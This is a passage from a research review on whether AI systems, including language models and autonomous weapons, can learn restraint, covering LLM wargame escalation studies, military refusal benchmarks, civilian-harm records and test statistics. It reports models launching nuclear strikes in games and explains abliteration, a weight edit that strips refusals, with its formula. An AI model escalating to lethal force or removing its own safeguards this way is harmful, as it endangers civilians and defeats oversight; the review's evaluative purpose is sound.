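Rivera and colleagues guessed that models may escalate, even in games that start in peace, because their training data includes the work of international relations scholars, who write much more about how nations escalate than about how they stop. They said future experiments would have to test this, and no direct test appears to have been published. In imitation-learning terms, their hypothesis is that the training data has too few examples of holding fire. Researchers could test it by further training two copies of a small open model, one on histories of wars and the other on histories of crises that ended peacefully, and then running both through the same games.

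The evidence is indirect and mixed. Rivera and colleagues found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 near opposite ends of the range for escalation, though both came from the same company and had probably learned from much of the same scholarship. Either later training or the models' abilities must therefore matter a great deal. Payne suggests that Cold War writing, which often treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, may have shaped his results. But he also considers that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

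Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed the language but not the strategy. Nine models each made the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. The prompt told them that their leaders expected a win, and a launch guaranteed one with no retaliation. It did not mention civilians or morality. The model's side was losing in one version, level with its opponent in another, and certain to win anyway in a third.

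Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of level games in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When it was winning, it launched in 40 per cent of games in English and 0 per cent in Japanese. When it was losing, language made little difference (97 and 90 per cent). Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of winning games when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. In Japanese, it often reasoned about lost lives and moral consequences, which the prompt had not mentioned.

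This fits the idea that a model takes some of its restraint from the text it has read, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims, but it is far from proof. Five of the nine models launched in most games regardless of language. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more restrained in Japanese than in English, but it launched in every game in French and Portuguese, compared with 53 per cent of games in English. No model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The differences may also come from later safety training that developers applied unevenly across languages, and Touchent could not inspect the training data.

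Telling Claude to reason in English raised its launch rate in winning games from 40 to 93 per cent, although the instruction added nothing about strategy. This smaller result may matter more to anyone who writes instructions for an armed system.

### Comparisons with human players

A high rate of violent choices means little without knowing what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with teams drawn from 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues summarise it as finding that the models can be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shift when the scenario changes. Whether the prompt described a player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. This suggests that telling a model to be a cautious officer may not make it more restrained.

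Rivera and colleagues likewise wrote that people in similar wargames tend to act more cautiously than their models did, though they did not test human players themselves. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as MBA students in four simulations, and notes that such systematic comparisons remain scarce. Neither the students nor the experts in these games had anything at stake or were deciding whether to shoot at someone, so a model that matched them would not thereby match people in a real crisis.

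### Prompts, temperature and fine-tuning

Users can make a model more restrained without retraining it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral-start game with one small open model, Mistral-7B, and tested two simple changes. They expected this model to be a hard case because it had little safety training.

The first change was to the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The second was to the prompt. In one version, the model had to write private thoughts about how to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others, and in another it had to write about de-escalation. A third version only added about 50 words of advice drawn from research on escalation.

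| Change | Mean escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Advice on escalation added | not given | 8% |
| Thoughts on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, the average number of nuclear actions per nation fell from 0.08 to zero. The nations still escalated somewhat over the 14 days in every version.

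The temperature result can be explained by the way lowering the temperature to T changes a policy's probabilities, raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them so that they add up to 1. If a gate policy gives 0.55 to warning, 0.30 to observing, 0.10 to referral and 0.05 to firing, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of firing from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent. But if a policy gives 0.9 to firing and 0.1 to warning, the same temperature raises the chance of firing to 98.8 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because language models apply temperature to each word rather than each action. Since a low temperature makes the most likely action even more likely, it would not restrain the models that launched in nearly every one of Touchent's games.

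Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, and that officials will use the models anyway. Their evidence is too limited to show that restrictions are premature. They tested one model, with ten games per setting, and their framework could not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A nation that did nothing for 14 days would have scored 0, better than the average in every setting. For the gate, this is something like measuring wrongful engagements but not over-passivity.

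A prompt is also easy to undo, as Touchent's instruction to reason in English showed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. Lower average escalation does not solve this problem, because the danger lies in rare choices.

Further training a finished model for restraint, known as fine-tuning, might have a more lasting effect than a prompt. Elbaum and Panter propose this as a next step, but no published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model for restraint and then tested it in a crisis game.

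The nearest work is in policing, where *DeEscalWild* (2026) fine-tuned five open models for simulated conversations between a police officer and a civilian. Two other models, acting as judges, both rated all five as better at de-escalation after fine-tuning. This is doubtful evidence of restraint in the armed party, because the officer was prompted to use standard calming techniques and the model under test appears to have played the civilian. Better scores could therefore mean that the simulated civilian calmed down more readily.

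Researchers could run a cheap experiment on crisis games by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on pairs of answers in which raters preferred the calmer step, plus some in which firmness was the right answer. They could then compare the effect with the 57 per cent reduction that the prompt achieved. They would also need a measure of the nations' goals, and test games with deadlines, which the training would leave out.

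### Refusing lawful requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse soldiers' legitimate questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 realistic questions written by US Army veterans. Each was a question that a soldier might legitimately ask and that a model might consider unsafe. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2 per cent. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8 per cent and answered 66.7 per cent. Other models evaded up to 21.3 per cent of the questions without openly refusing.

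These figures do not show how often models refuse military questions in general, because the veterans chose questions likely to provoke a refusal. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, found refusals rare, with Qwen 3 Next 80B refusing 1.7 per cent of its questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku 1.1 per cent. The few refusals tended to be on the most serious matters, such as who may be engaged under the rules of engagement and how to handle detainees. A model that refuses such a question leaves the soldier to decide without an answer, which is different from deciding to hold fire.

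FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, and they want refusals gone. They tried a method called abliteration on their own model, which refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' questions. The method averages the network's internal signals over a set of harmful prompts, does the same for harmless prompts, and takes the difference as a direction, r. It then removes that direction from the network's weights W:

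W ← W − r rᵀ W

where r has length 1. The share of questions that the model answered rose from 3 to 69.5 per cent, and its scores on military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. To answer 93 per cent of the questions, the model had to lose about 14 per cent on those tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues therefore recommend training military models from an earlier stage without the safety examples that cause refusals, though they also say that many other safety behaviours should stay.

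Researchers dispute whether removing a model's refusals also removes useful caution. The tests cannot settle this, because the military ones covered subjects such as combat medicine, logistics and vehicle maintenance, and none measured restraint. There is some reason to worry. The prompts used to find the direction r were a software library's standard set, not military ones, so the method removes whatever separates harmful from harmless requests in general. At the setting that gave 69.5 per cent, the model also did 13 per cent worse on a test of resisting popular misconceptions, against an average loss of 2.3 per cent on general tests. GPT-4-Base's violence is a further warning, since it shows how a model may behave without any safety training.

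On the other side, refusing to talk about violence and declining to choose it seem to be largely separate habits. Touchent found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same choice was a move in a board game. GPT-5.2 appears in four of the studies, and its results differ enormously:

| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
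| FitzGerald and colleagues | Answer veterans' military questions | Refused 95.2% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a country in a crisis, one answer from five | Nuclear use in at most 1.9% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country, no deadline | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne | Lead a country, with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use in every game |
| Touchent | Make the last move of a board game | Launched in 93 to 100% of games |

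The studies used different settings, so the rows are not exactly comparable, but the same model refused nearly all the veterans' questions and launched in nearly all of Touchent's games. A high refusal rate is therefore no evidence that a model will hold back when it has to act. Removing refusals also need not remove restraint, because the model may have little restraint to begin with.

Anyone with a modest computer could test whether abliterated models choose force more often than the originals. Abliterated versions of open models are freely available, including one of Gemma 3 12B that FitzGerald and colleagues tested, and Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts. The test would involve running the original and the altered model through the same crisis questions several times each.

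## What records of human decisions can and cannot teach

An autonomous weapon trained by imitation would learn from records of soldiers' decisions, but armies record shots far more carefully than decisions to hold fire.

### Why held shots leave no trace

ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, began tracking civilian harm in late 2008. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes its log as a spreadsheet with the date, time and place of each incident, the unit, the type of operation and the number of civilians harmed. If a soldier aimed at a car and then lowered the rifle, nobody was harmed, so the staff had nothing to enter. The TNO air defence data have the same gap because they contain only encounters that ended in a shot. Even for casualties, the first reliable figures date from 2009, the eighth year of the war, according to *Reducing and Mitigating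 Civilian Casualties* (2013) by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a Pentagon lessons-learned office.

Lewis and Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that serves the US military, describe two cases in which troops held fire. In the first, a soldier fires a warning flare at a car that has ignored earlier signals, but the car keeps coming. The soldier notices that the air is hazy and decides there is time for a second flare, and the driver stops. In the second, a helicopter crew sees two people digging in a road that military vehicles often use. Nothing forces the crew to attack at once, so they move to another angle and see that the diggers are children. Both accounts give the reason for waiting and what the extra time revealed, and a policy trained on the video alone would learn neither.

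Armies have had few incentives to write accounts of soldiers holding fire. In 2010 Nick Carter, the British general in command in southern Afghanistan, proposed a medal for soldiers who showed restraint. The idea never won broad support, according to *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017). Each medal would have needed a written citation, so the scheme might have produced a small archive of such cases.

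Some relevant records are closed to outsiders. Jones, King and Tanner (2016), in *Need for Escalation of Force Training Capability at the Small Unit Level*, searched the Marine Corps database of lessons learned for "non-lethal" and found 805 entries. They could not release the details, so outsiders cannot tell how many entries describe a soldier who could have fired but did not.

### When nobody learns who was in the car

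A complete log of when soldiers fired and when they held fire would be enough to train a policy that copies them. Estimating p, the probability that a car is hostile, also requires knowing who was in each car, and whether anybody finds out depends on the soldiers' decisions.

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and their colleagues formalised the selective-labels problem in 2017, using American bail decisions. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have skipped court. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a parallel in child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes only for the families they investigate, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem pervasive well beyond criminal justice.

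Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars approach a checkpoint fast enough to worry the soldiers. The soldiers fire on 50, inspect them afterwards and find attackers in 48. They hold fire on the other 950, of which 900 stop and pass through without a search and 50 turn back. Two of the cars that turn back are carrying bombs, but nobody finds out. The true share of attackers is 50 in 1,000, or 0.05, but a classifier trained on the inspected cars would estimate that share at 0.96. That is above the firing threshold of 0.952, so a robot that relied on the classifier would fire on every fast car, including 950 harmless ones.

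The soldiers did much better because they reacted to something the cameras missed, perhaps the driver's face. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), Y is whether the car is hostile, X is what the sensors recorded, and D = 1 means that the soldiers fired. The designers want P(Y | X), but the classifier estimates P(Y | X, D = 1).

A judge who grants bail learns how the defendant then behaves. At the gate, soldiers who shoot can look inside the car afterwards, but those who hold fire don't learn what was in it unless someone searches it. A warning can also change what the driver does, so an attacker who turns round at the siren looks the same in the log as a lost family.

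The label after a shot may be wrong too. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) quotes a 2010 Pentagon press release about a man whom troops killed in Helmand "when he displayed hostile intent". The clinic could not establish whether he was a civilian or an insurgent. After a raid in Ghazni the same year, the American unit's inquiry found that Rangers had returned fire and that a bullet had passed through a fighter and hit a woman behind him. But an Afghan presidential inquiry concluded that nobody had threatened the Rangers and that there were no Taliban in the house. If soldiers at the invented checkpoint record the two harmless cars as hostile, the classifier learns p = 1, and the robot will fire however large the penalty for wrongful shots.

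Statisticians have proposed several remedies, and they suit a checkpoint to different degrees.

One option is to acknowledge what the data cannot show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when the person deciding saw information that nobody recorded, the data only narrow an algorithm's performance to a range. Among the 1,000 cars, the share of attackers could be anywhere from 0.048, if every spared car was harmless, to 0.998, if every spared car was hostile. Estimating a single figure requires two assumptions. Among cars that look the same in the records, the choice of which to inspect must be unrelated to who was inside, and every kind of car must have some chance of inspection. Shooting at cars that look dangerous violates the first assumption.

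Random searches would satisfy both for the cars that stop. If soldiers search 90 of the 900, chosen by lot, and find no attacker, they can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 30 of the 900 (3.3 per cent) are hostile. They still would not know whether the 50 that turned back were hostile. The upper end of the range falls from 0.998 to about 0.13, which is enough to show that speed alone never justifies a shot.

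The bail researchers used differences between judges, since courts assign cases more or less at random and some judges release more people than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 per cent of defendants and a stricter one releases 80 per cent. Researchers can have an algorithm pick the riskiest of the defendants the lenient judge released and jail them on paper until its release rate is also 80 per cent. They can then compare how many of the remaining defendants missed their court dates with how many of the stricter judge's did. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the idea with instrumental variables, a method from economics that treats the assignment of a decision-maker as a natural experiment. The same comparison at the gate would need some crews who search many cars and others who search few, on a roster that ignores how dangerous each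 shift looks. Commanders who send their best crews to the worst posts would spoil it.

A third remedy fills in missing labels where experts agree. If nearly every experienced soldier would wave a certain kind of car through, the method treats such cars as harmless. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this with simulated experts, including some who shared a bias. The method outperformed the alternatives everywhere except in what the paper calls its failure mode. For a weapon, the danger is again a mistake that the whole unit shares. If every soldier reads a certain gesture as a threat, the method will label as hostile everyone who makes it.

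Other researchers let the system make some decisions just to learn the outcome. A lender can grant a few doubtful loans to see whether they are repaid. An army could not lawfully shoot at doubtful cars to find out who is inside, so at the gate the system would again have to learn from searches.

### How soldiers misjudge hostile intent

American troops may fire in self-defence at someone who shows "hostile intent", which their standing rules of 2005 define as the threat of imminent use of force. Under these rules, imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. The Harvard clinic interviewed about 50 people, including veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, military lawyers and embedded journalists, and concluded that the rule was too vague and broad.

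Checkpoints produced some of the hardest cases. Soldiers followed a sequence of steps: shout, use a dazzling light or other non-lethal means, show the weapon, take a split second to look again, and shoot. Interviewees described many innocent reasons why drivers kept coming. One driver was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital, and others had faulty brakes, a loud radio, a mobile phone or no glasses. One officer said that nine times out of ten, people who came too close "just weren't paying attention".

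An Army lawyer said that when a car keeps speeding after a warning shot, soldiers can presume bad intentions, because the driver has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose. This inference can be weak. If one car in ten is hostile when the warnings begin, as the officer estimated, and 80 per cent of harmless drivers but only 10 per cent of attackers brake, as in the earlier siren example, then p for a car that drives on is 0.33, or two harmless cars for each attacker. The one in ten is a single officer's recollection, but p would stay below 0.952 even if half the cars were hostile at the start.

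The Harvard clinic used United Nations figures to estimate the scale of the harm. From 2008 to 2013, forces on the Afghan government's side killed 2,931 civilians, fewer than the Taliban and their allies killed. Checkpoint and convoy incidents accounted for 205 of the 2,931 deaths, searches and night raids for 332, and air strikes for 1,513. These operations often depend on judgements of hostile intent, but the figures do not show how many deaths came from misjudging it.

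CNA's work gets closer to the causes of civilian harm. Its analysts have examined about 2,000 incidents in several wars. Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half the incidents, soldiers had mistaken civilians for the enemy and targeted them. Commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that most of the civilians killed were near a genuine target. A Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis study calls such misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, but Lewis wrote that study too, so it is not independent confirmation.

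Several patterns that Lewis and Ilachinski describe would pass straight into a copied policy:

- Soldiers in Iraq fired on approaching vehicles at distances far greater than self-defence required.
- Troops warned drivers with green lasers, which some drivers took as a signal to go, and then fired when they did not stop.
- Air strikes that began in self-defence sometimes continued after the danger had passed.
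- Surveillance crews followed a real target, lost it without noticing, and directed an attack at a civilian vehicle instead.

In the laser case, a policy would learn that drivers who ignore a laser are hostile, because the soldiers fired on them. In fact, the drivers drove on because of the colour of the light. Oversampling hold-fire records would make the policy slower to fire on such drivers, but would not teach it why they drove on.

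CNA's evidence has its own selection problem. The collection includes only incidents that harmed civilians, so it shows how mistaken shots happened but not how often soldiers in the same position held fire. CNA partly corrects for this by dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes, which gives the risk per strike. Calculating the risk per encounter would also require a count of strikes that crews considered and rejected.

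Intuition about restraint can be wrong, and records of harm are useful for checking it. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. CNA's analysis found that overall civilian harm rose, since troops had lost one of their few ways to alert a driver.

### The "courageous restraint" policy

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander in Afghanistan, issued a directive that limited air strikes and other heavy fire where civilians might be present. He accepted that this carried some risk for his own troops. The approach, which became known as courageous restraint, is the closest thing to a large field trial of teaching people to hold fire.

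Coalition and Afghan government forces harmed fewer civilians, although civilian deaths overall rose sharply and the Taliban caused most of them. Felter and Shapiro report that casualties observers attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28 per cent in the following year. ISAF caused about 0.04 civilian casualties per combat incident before and about 0.02 afterwards. This rate is more informative than the 28 per cent drop because it allows for changes in the amount of fighting. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported NATO figures showing that coalition forces killed 19 civilians between the start of July and late August, compared with 151 in roughly the same period of 2008.

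The written directive cannot explain all of the fall, because Felter and Shapiro date its start to late May, several weeks before the directive, when commanders had begun to stress the issue. Their data also begin only in January 2009, so they show little about how much the rate normally varied.

The effect on soldiers is harder to establish. The Washington Times (2013) quoted Wayne Simmons, whom it described as a retired intelligence officer, as saying that casualties more than doubled between January 2009 and August 2010 because of the new rules. Simmons is an unreliable source because he pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud over an invented CIA career. Military spokesmen in 2009 attributed the rising deaths to the arrival of more troops and a push into Taliban-controlled areas. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent increase in friendly casualties from the measures to protect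 civilians. Even if Simmons's figure is right, a doubling of total casualties during a troop surge is poor evidence against the rules. The absence of apparent harm is not strong evidence for them either. A better test would compare soldiers' casualties per combat incident in similar districts where units applied the directive more and less strictly.

Some harms of restricting fire are clear from individual cases. Felter and Shapiro describe a Ranger platoon that came under fire from a thick-walled compound and had one man seriously wounded. Its request for a helicopter missile was refused, and it had to withdraw. The restrictions protected Taliban fighters as well as civilians, and Felter and Shapiro think this probably contributed to the overall rise in civilian deaths.

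Holding fire also had benefits that no recording of the encounter would capture. In Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces harmed civilians led to about two additional attacks in the district over the next two weeks, and to fewer tips from residents. A study for ISAF found that attacks stayed higher for 14 weeks after ISAF forces killed civilians. A policy can learn to copy decisions without data on these effects, but anyone who scores the decisions, or designs a reward from them, will undervalue restraint if they count only what happened during the encounter.

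Records from this period would mix several kinds of holding fire. Pulitzer Center reporting describes soldiers who believed they had to identify the man shooting at them before they could fire back, and who waited under fire until the attackers had gone. Stars and Stripes, the US military's newspaper, mentions a commander who reportedly forbade soldiers to chamber a round on patrol. In 2010, McChrystal's successor, David Petraeus, issued a new directive that barred subordinate commanders from tightening the guidance without his approval, according to the portions made public by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region.

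A developer who labelled all these moments "hold fire" and oversampled them would teach the system to be too passive as well as restrained. Each record therefore needs to include the orders in force at the time and whether the soldiers had understood them.

### Shoot or don't-shoot experiments

In experiments on decisions to shoot, researchers determine in advance who is armed. Participants typically see a person holding a gun or a harmless object and must quickly choose whether to shoot. Most of these studies involve American police officers or students, so they apply to soldiers and autonomous weapons only by analogy.

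What police officers expect to see strongly affects whether they shoot. In 2020, Paul Taylor put 306 working officers through a simulator in which a man pulled out a phone. About 62 per cent of officers shot him if the dispatcher had wrongly reported that he seemed to have a gun, compared with about 28 per cent of those who had heard nothing about a weapon and 6 per cent of those who had heard that he was holding a phone. If developers recorded equal numbers of officers from the first two groups and left out the radio message, a policy trained on the video would learn to shoot a man with a phone about 45 per cent of the time, because it could not tell which officers had heard the false report.

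Time pressure can turn a bias in reaction times into wrong decisions to shoot. Joshua Correll and colleagues reported in 2002 that students, about 40 in each experiment, shot armed Black men faster than armed white men in a video game. The bias appeared mainly in reaction times when students had 850 milliseconds to respond, but with 630 milliseconds they were more likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. Fatigue may add to the bias. In a 2013 study by Debbie Ma and colleagues, police recruits who had slept less showed more racial bias.

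The direction of the bias depends on the method, however. Lois James and colleagues tested 80 patrol officers in 2016 with life-size video scenes and modified handguns. The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects. Developers should therefore measure the bias in a set of recordings before training, rather than assume they know what it is.

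Training can reduce wrongful shots either by making people better at telling a gun from a phone or by making them more reluctant to shoot at anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of armed people that a participant shoots, F the share of unarmed people, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

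where d′ measures how well the person discriminates and c how reluctant they are to shoot. With invented results:

| Participants | Armed people shot | Unarmed people shot | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After course A | 75% | 8% | 2.08 | 0.37 |
| After course B | 90% | 8% | 2.69 | 0.06 |

Both courses cut wrongful shots from 20 to 8 per cent. Course A did this by making participants hold fire against more armed people as well, much as raising a copied policy's firing threshold would, so only the decisions of course B's graduates can teach the policy something new.

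Correll and colleagues applied this analysis in 2007 to more than 200 police officers and more than 100 civilians. Officers were faster and more accurate. Civilians were readier to shoot Black targets than white ones, while officers applied the same standard to both. Both groups still reacted more slowly when a target contradicted the stereotype. Students showed a similar pattern after practice, which suggests that training can correct the decision without removing the bias. In 2015 Adam Biggs and colleagues found that three one-hour sessions of practice at withholding a response reduced the number of civilians that people shot in a simulation, and that practice at visual search did not. The response training is worth copying only if it did not also make participants miss more armed targets.

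### Simulated examples against field records

Simulators solve the problem of missing labels. The software stores who is in each car and records the outcome of every held shot, including when the car turns back. Simulators are also the only safe way to collect many near misses.

Military simulators were a poor source of records of human decisions when Jones and colleagues examined them. They report that live-fire training usually offers only two choices, to shoot or not to shoot, and that virtual trainers included almost no non-lethal weapons, although the US military had fielded more than 50 such devices. A policy trained to copy soldiers in those sessions would have few, if any, examples of them using a warning light or a barrier. Jones and colleagues recommended more accurate distances, realistic effects for non-lethal weapons and better models of crowds. Their employers buy training systems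 and non-lethal weapons, so they had an interest in that conclusion, but the lack of non-lethal options would still limit what a system could learn about restraint.

Trainees at a simulated checkpoint also feel no fear, and they know that the instructors have probably included an attacker. Taylor's results suggest how much this expectation could change their decisions. If half the simulated cars are hostile, soldiers may learn to fire sooner than they should at a checkpoint where attackers are rare, and a policy trained on their decisions will copy them.

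Field records cover decisions made in real danger, and they include odd circumstances that scenario writers would not invent, such as a driver without glasses. Developers could take situations from the Harvard interviews and CNA's incidents, rebuild them in a simulator with and without an attacker, and record what soldiers do. They would then compare how often soldiers fire in the simulator with how often real units fire, since a large difference would mean that the simulator had changed the soldiers' behaviour.

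Armies could also start to log the times soldiers hold fire. A useful log would cover every occasion on which soldiers begin the warning steps, recording what they saw, how the driver responded, why they held fire, the orders in force, and whether a search established who was in the car. If nothing established this, the entry should read "unknown". CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) urges the Pentagon to maintain information about civilians as it does about friendly forces and threats, and such a log would be one way to begin.

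Soldiers may resist logging held shots, because the log would also document every attacker they let go. Under the US Army's 2012 manual on civilian casualties, investigators are already supposed to question soldiers' judgements of hostile intent while avoiding an "overly punitive environment". Soldiers who expect punishment for a held shot will leave out the doubtful cases, which are the most important ones for training a policy.

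## Tests, trials and incidents: does restraint hold outside training?

Better records of held shots would give a policy more to learn from, but developers would still have to check how the trained policy behaves. They can test it in a simulator and then in field trials, and armed forces can study its behavior in service. Almost none of the public evidence from these sources directly concerns learned restraint. The closest is a benchmark that American companies and universities published in May 2026.

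### How REBAR scores an agent

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether an autonomous agent behaves ethically and lawfully on a mission. A language model turns a user's plain-English description of the mission into settings for a photorealistic simulator, and other software produces many variants with different weather, GPS quality or numbers of bystanders. The agent carries out the mission in each variant, and scoring software checks the logs against a list of pass-or-fail items. One item requires a drone to detect a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show the vehicle.

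Each item has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends only on the simulator settings. For spotting vehicles, the relevant settings are rain, fog, altitude and time of day. Suppose that in one run the rain rates 20, the fog 30, the altitude just over 50 and the time of day about 66. The run's difficulty is 20, the lowest of the four, because Diller and colleagues hold that a pass can certify an agent only up to the easiest condition it faced.

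The second number, confidence, is the share of items that the agent passed. A passed item scores its difficulty, with a small adjustment for how far the agent was above or below the pass mark. The score for a group of items is the lowest score among those the agent passed, and failed items are left out. The table follows an example from the paper, with three items of difficulty 30, 80 and 50.

| | Item of difficulty 30 | Item of difficulty 80 | Item of difficulty 50 | Score | Confidence |
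|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

Failing the easiest item raised the average score to 40, from the 30 an agent would have scored by passing every item in both runs. Diller and colleagues chose this method to record successes and failures separately. It works if people read both numbers, but a commander who compared two agents by score alone could pick the worse one.

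Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searched for and reported military assets, such as a mobile radar. They created 215 configurations with 12 levels of difficulty and published results for eight of them. The agent was good at recognising bystanders, enemy forces and other objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But even in easy configurations, its confidence was low on the criterion of not marking targets close to civilian bystanders. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy the agent where civilians are likely to be present.

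The agent could see the bystanders, so better perception would not have helped. According to the paper, it engaged a target after a confident detection, several observations from different angles and a consistent label from frame to frame. None of these conditions takes account of people nearby. The paper does not mention any training to hold back near civilians, so the result shows what happens without restraint but cannot show whether learned restraint would last. The agent also only marked targets, which is a step short of firing on them.

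The settings rated easy may not all have been easy, either. Because each run is rated by its easiest factor, a run in light rain and thick fog counts as easy. This avoids giving too much credit for a pass, but it can make a failure in hard conditions look like a failure in easy ones.

### The ASIMOV programme

The REBAR paper credits DARPA with funding the work but does not name the programme. It is almost certainly ASIMOV, for which DARPA invited bids in January 2024 (*Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, 2024). That December, Kitware (2024) announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract and named partners including the University of Pennsylvania, Duality AI, Charles River Analytics and David Barnes LLC. All of them appear among the affiliations on the REBAR paper. Duality AI (2025), which makes the simulator that REBAR uses, later announced that it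 was working on ASIMOV with Kitware and another contractor, CoVar.

ASIMOV is a programme to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. It does not build weapons or autonomous software. DARPA (2024) listed seven contractors with different approaches, and the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

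Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, gives the programme's length as 24 months in two phases. If that period began with the contracts, the programme should be ending about now, in December 2026. On DARPA's *ASIMOV* page in January 2026, the benchmarks were still something the programme would produce "if successful", and DARPA does not appear to have announced results, an extension or an end since.

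Another DARPA-funded team, which includes researchers from Lockheed Martin and Ronald Arkin, the designer of the ethical governor, has proposed a different scale. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, would give a system a number for legal compliance, where 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 is the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Letters would record conduct beyond the minimum, such as deliberately making sacrifices to reduce civilian harm. The grade would combine the difficulty of the task, the system's design and testing record, and its behaviour in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment block and a parked taxi.

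In Arkin and colleagues' scheme, a good result elsewhere cannot cancel a zero, which is an advantage over REBAR's averages. But they describe the scheme as still under development and report no scores, so nobody can yet compare how the two methods would grade the same agent.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a developer claims that the robot at the gate makes a wrongful engagement in fewer than one decision in 10,000. If the true rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no wrongful engagement in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. To support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials that a robot with a rate of exactly one in 10,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

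(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or roughly three divided by the claimed rate. If any trial fails, the claim requires more trials.

| Wrongful engagements seen | Trials needed to claim fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |

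A system that is better than claimed can still fail this test. A robot with a true failure rate of one in 20,000, half the claimed rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 285,000. Testers who expect some failures should therefore plan for more trials from the start.

The claim also means little until the developer defines what counts as one decision. If the robot decides once a second, it makes 21,600 decisions in a six-hour shift, and a rate of one in 10,000 would allow about two wrongful shots per shift. If a decision is a whole encounter with a car, and 50 gates each see 200 cars a day, the same rate allows one wrongful shot a day across all the gates. Only a harmless car can be wrongly engaged, so testers should state the rate per harmless car. They need separate trials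 with attackers to measure missed engagements.

REBAR's 215 configurations are far too few to support such a claim, and Diller and colleagues do not make one. If the configurations were spread evenly over 12 levels, there would be about 18 per level. Even 18 passes out of 18 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 15 per cent.

### Why simulated trials count for less

A simulator can run 30,000 encounters overnight, but the encounters are rarely independent. Suppose testers build 300 scenes and create 100 versions of each by changing the weather and the colour of a car. If the robot handles one version correctly, it will probably handle most of the others too, so testing them adds little evidence.

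Survey statisticians correct for correlated trials by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scene and ρ is the correlation between results within a scene. The correction is only approximate for rare failures.

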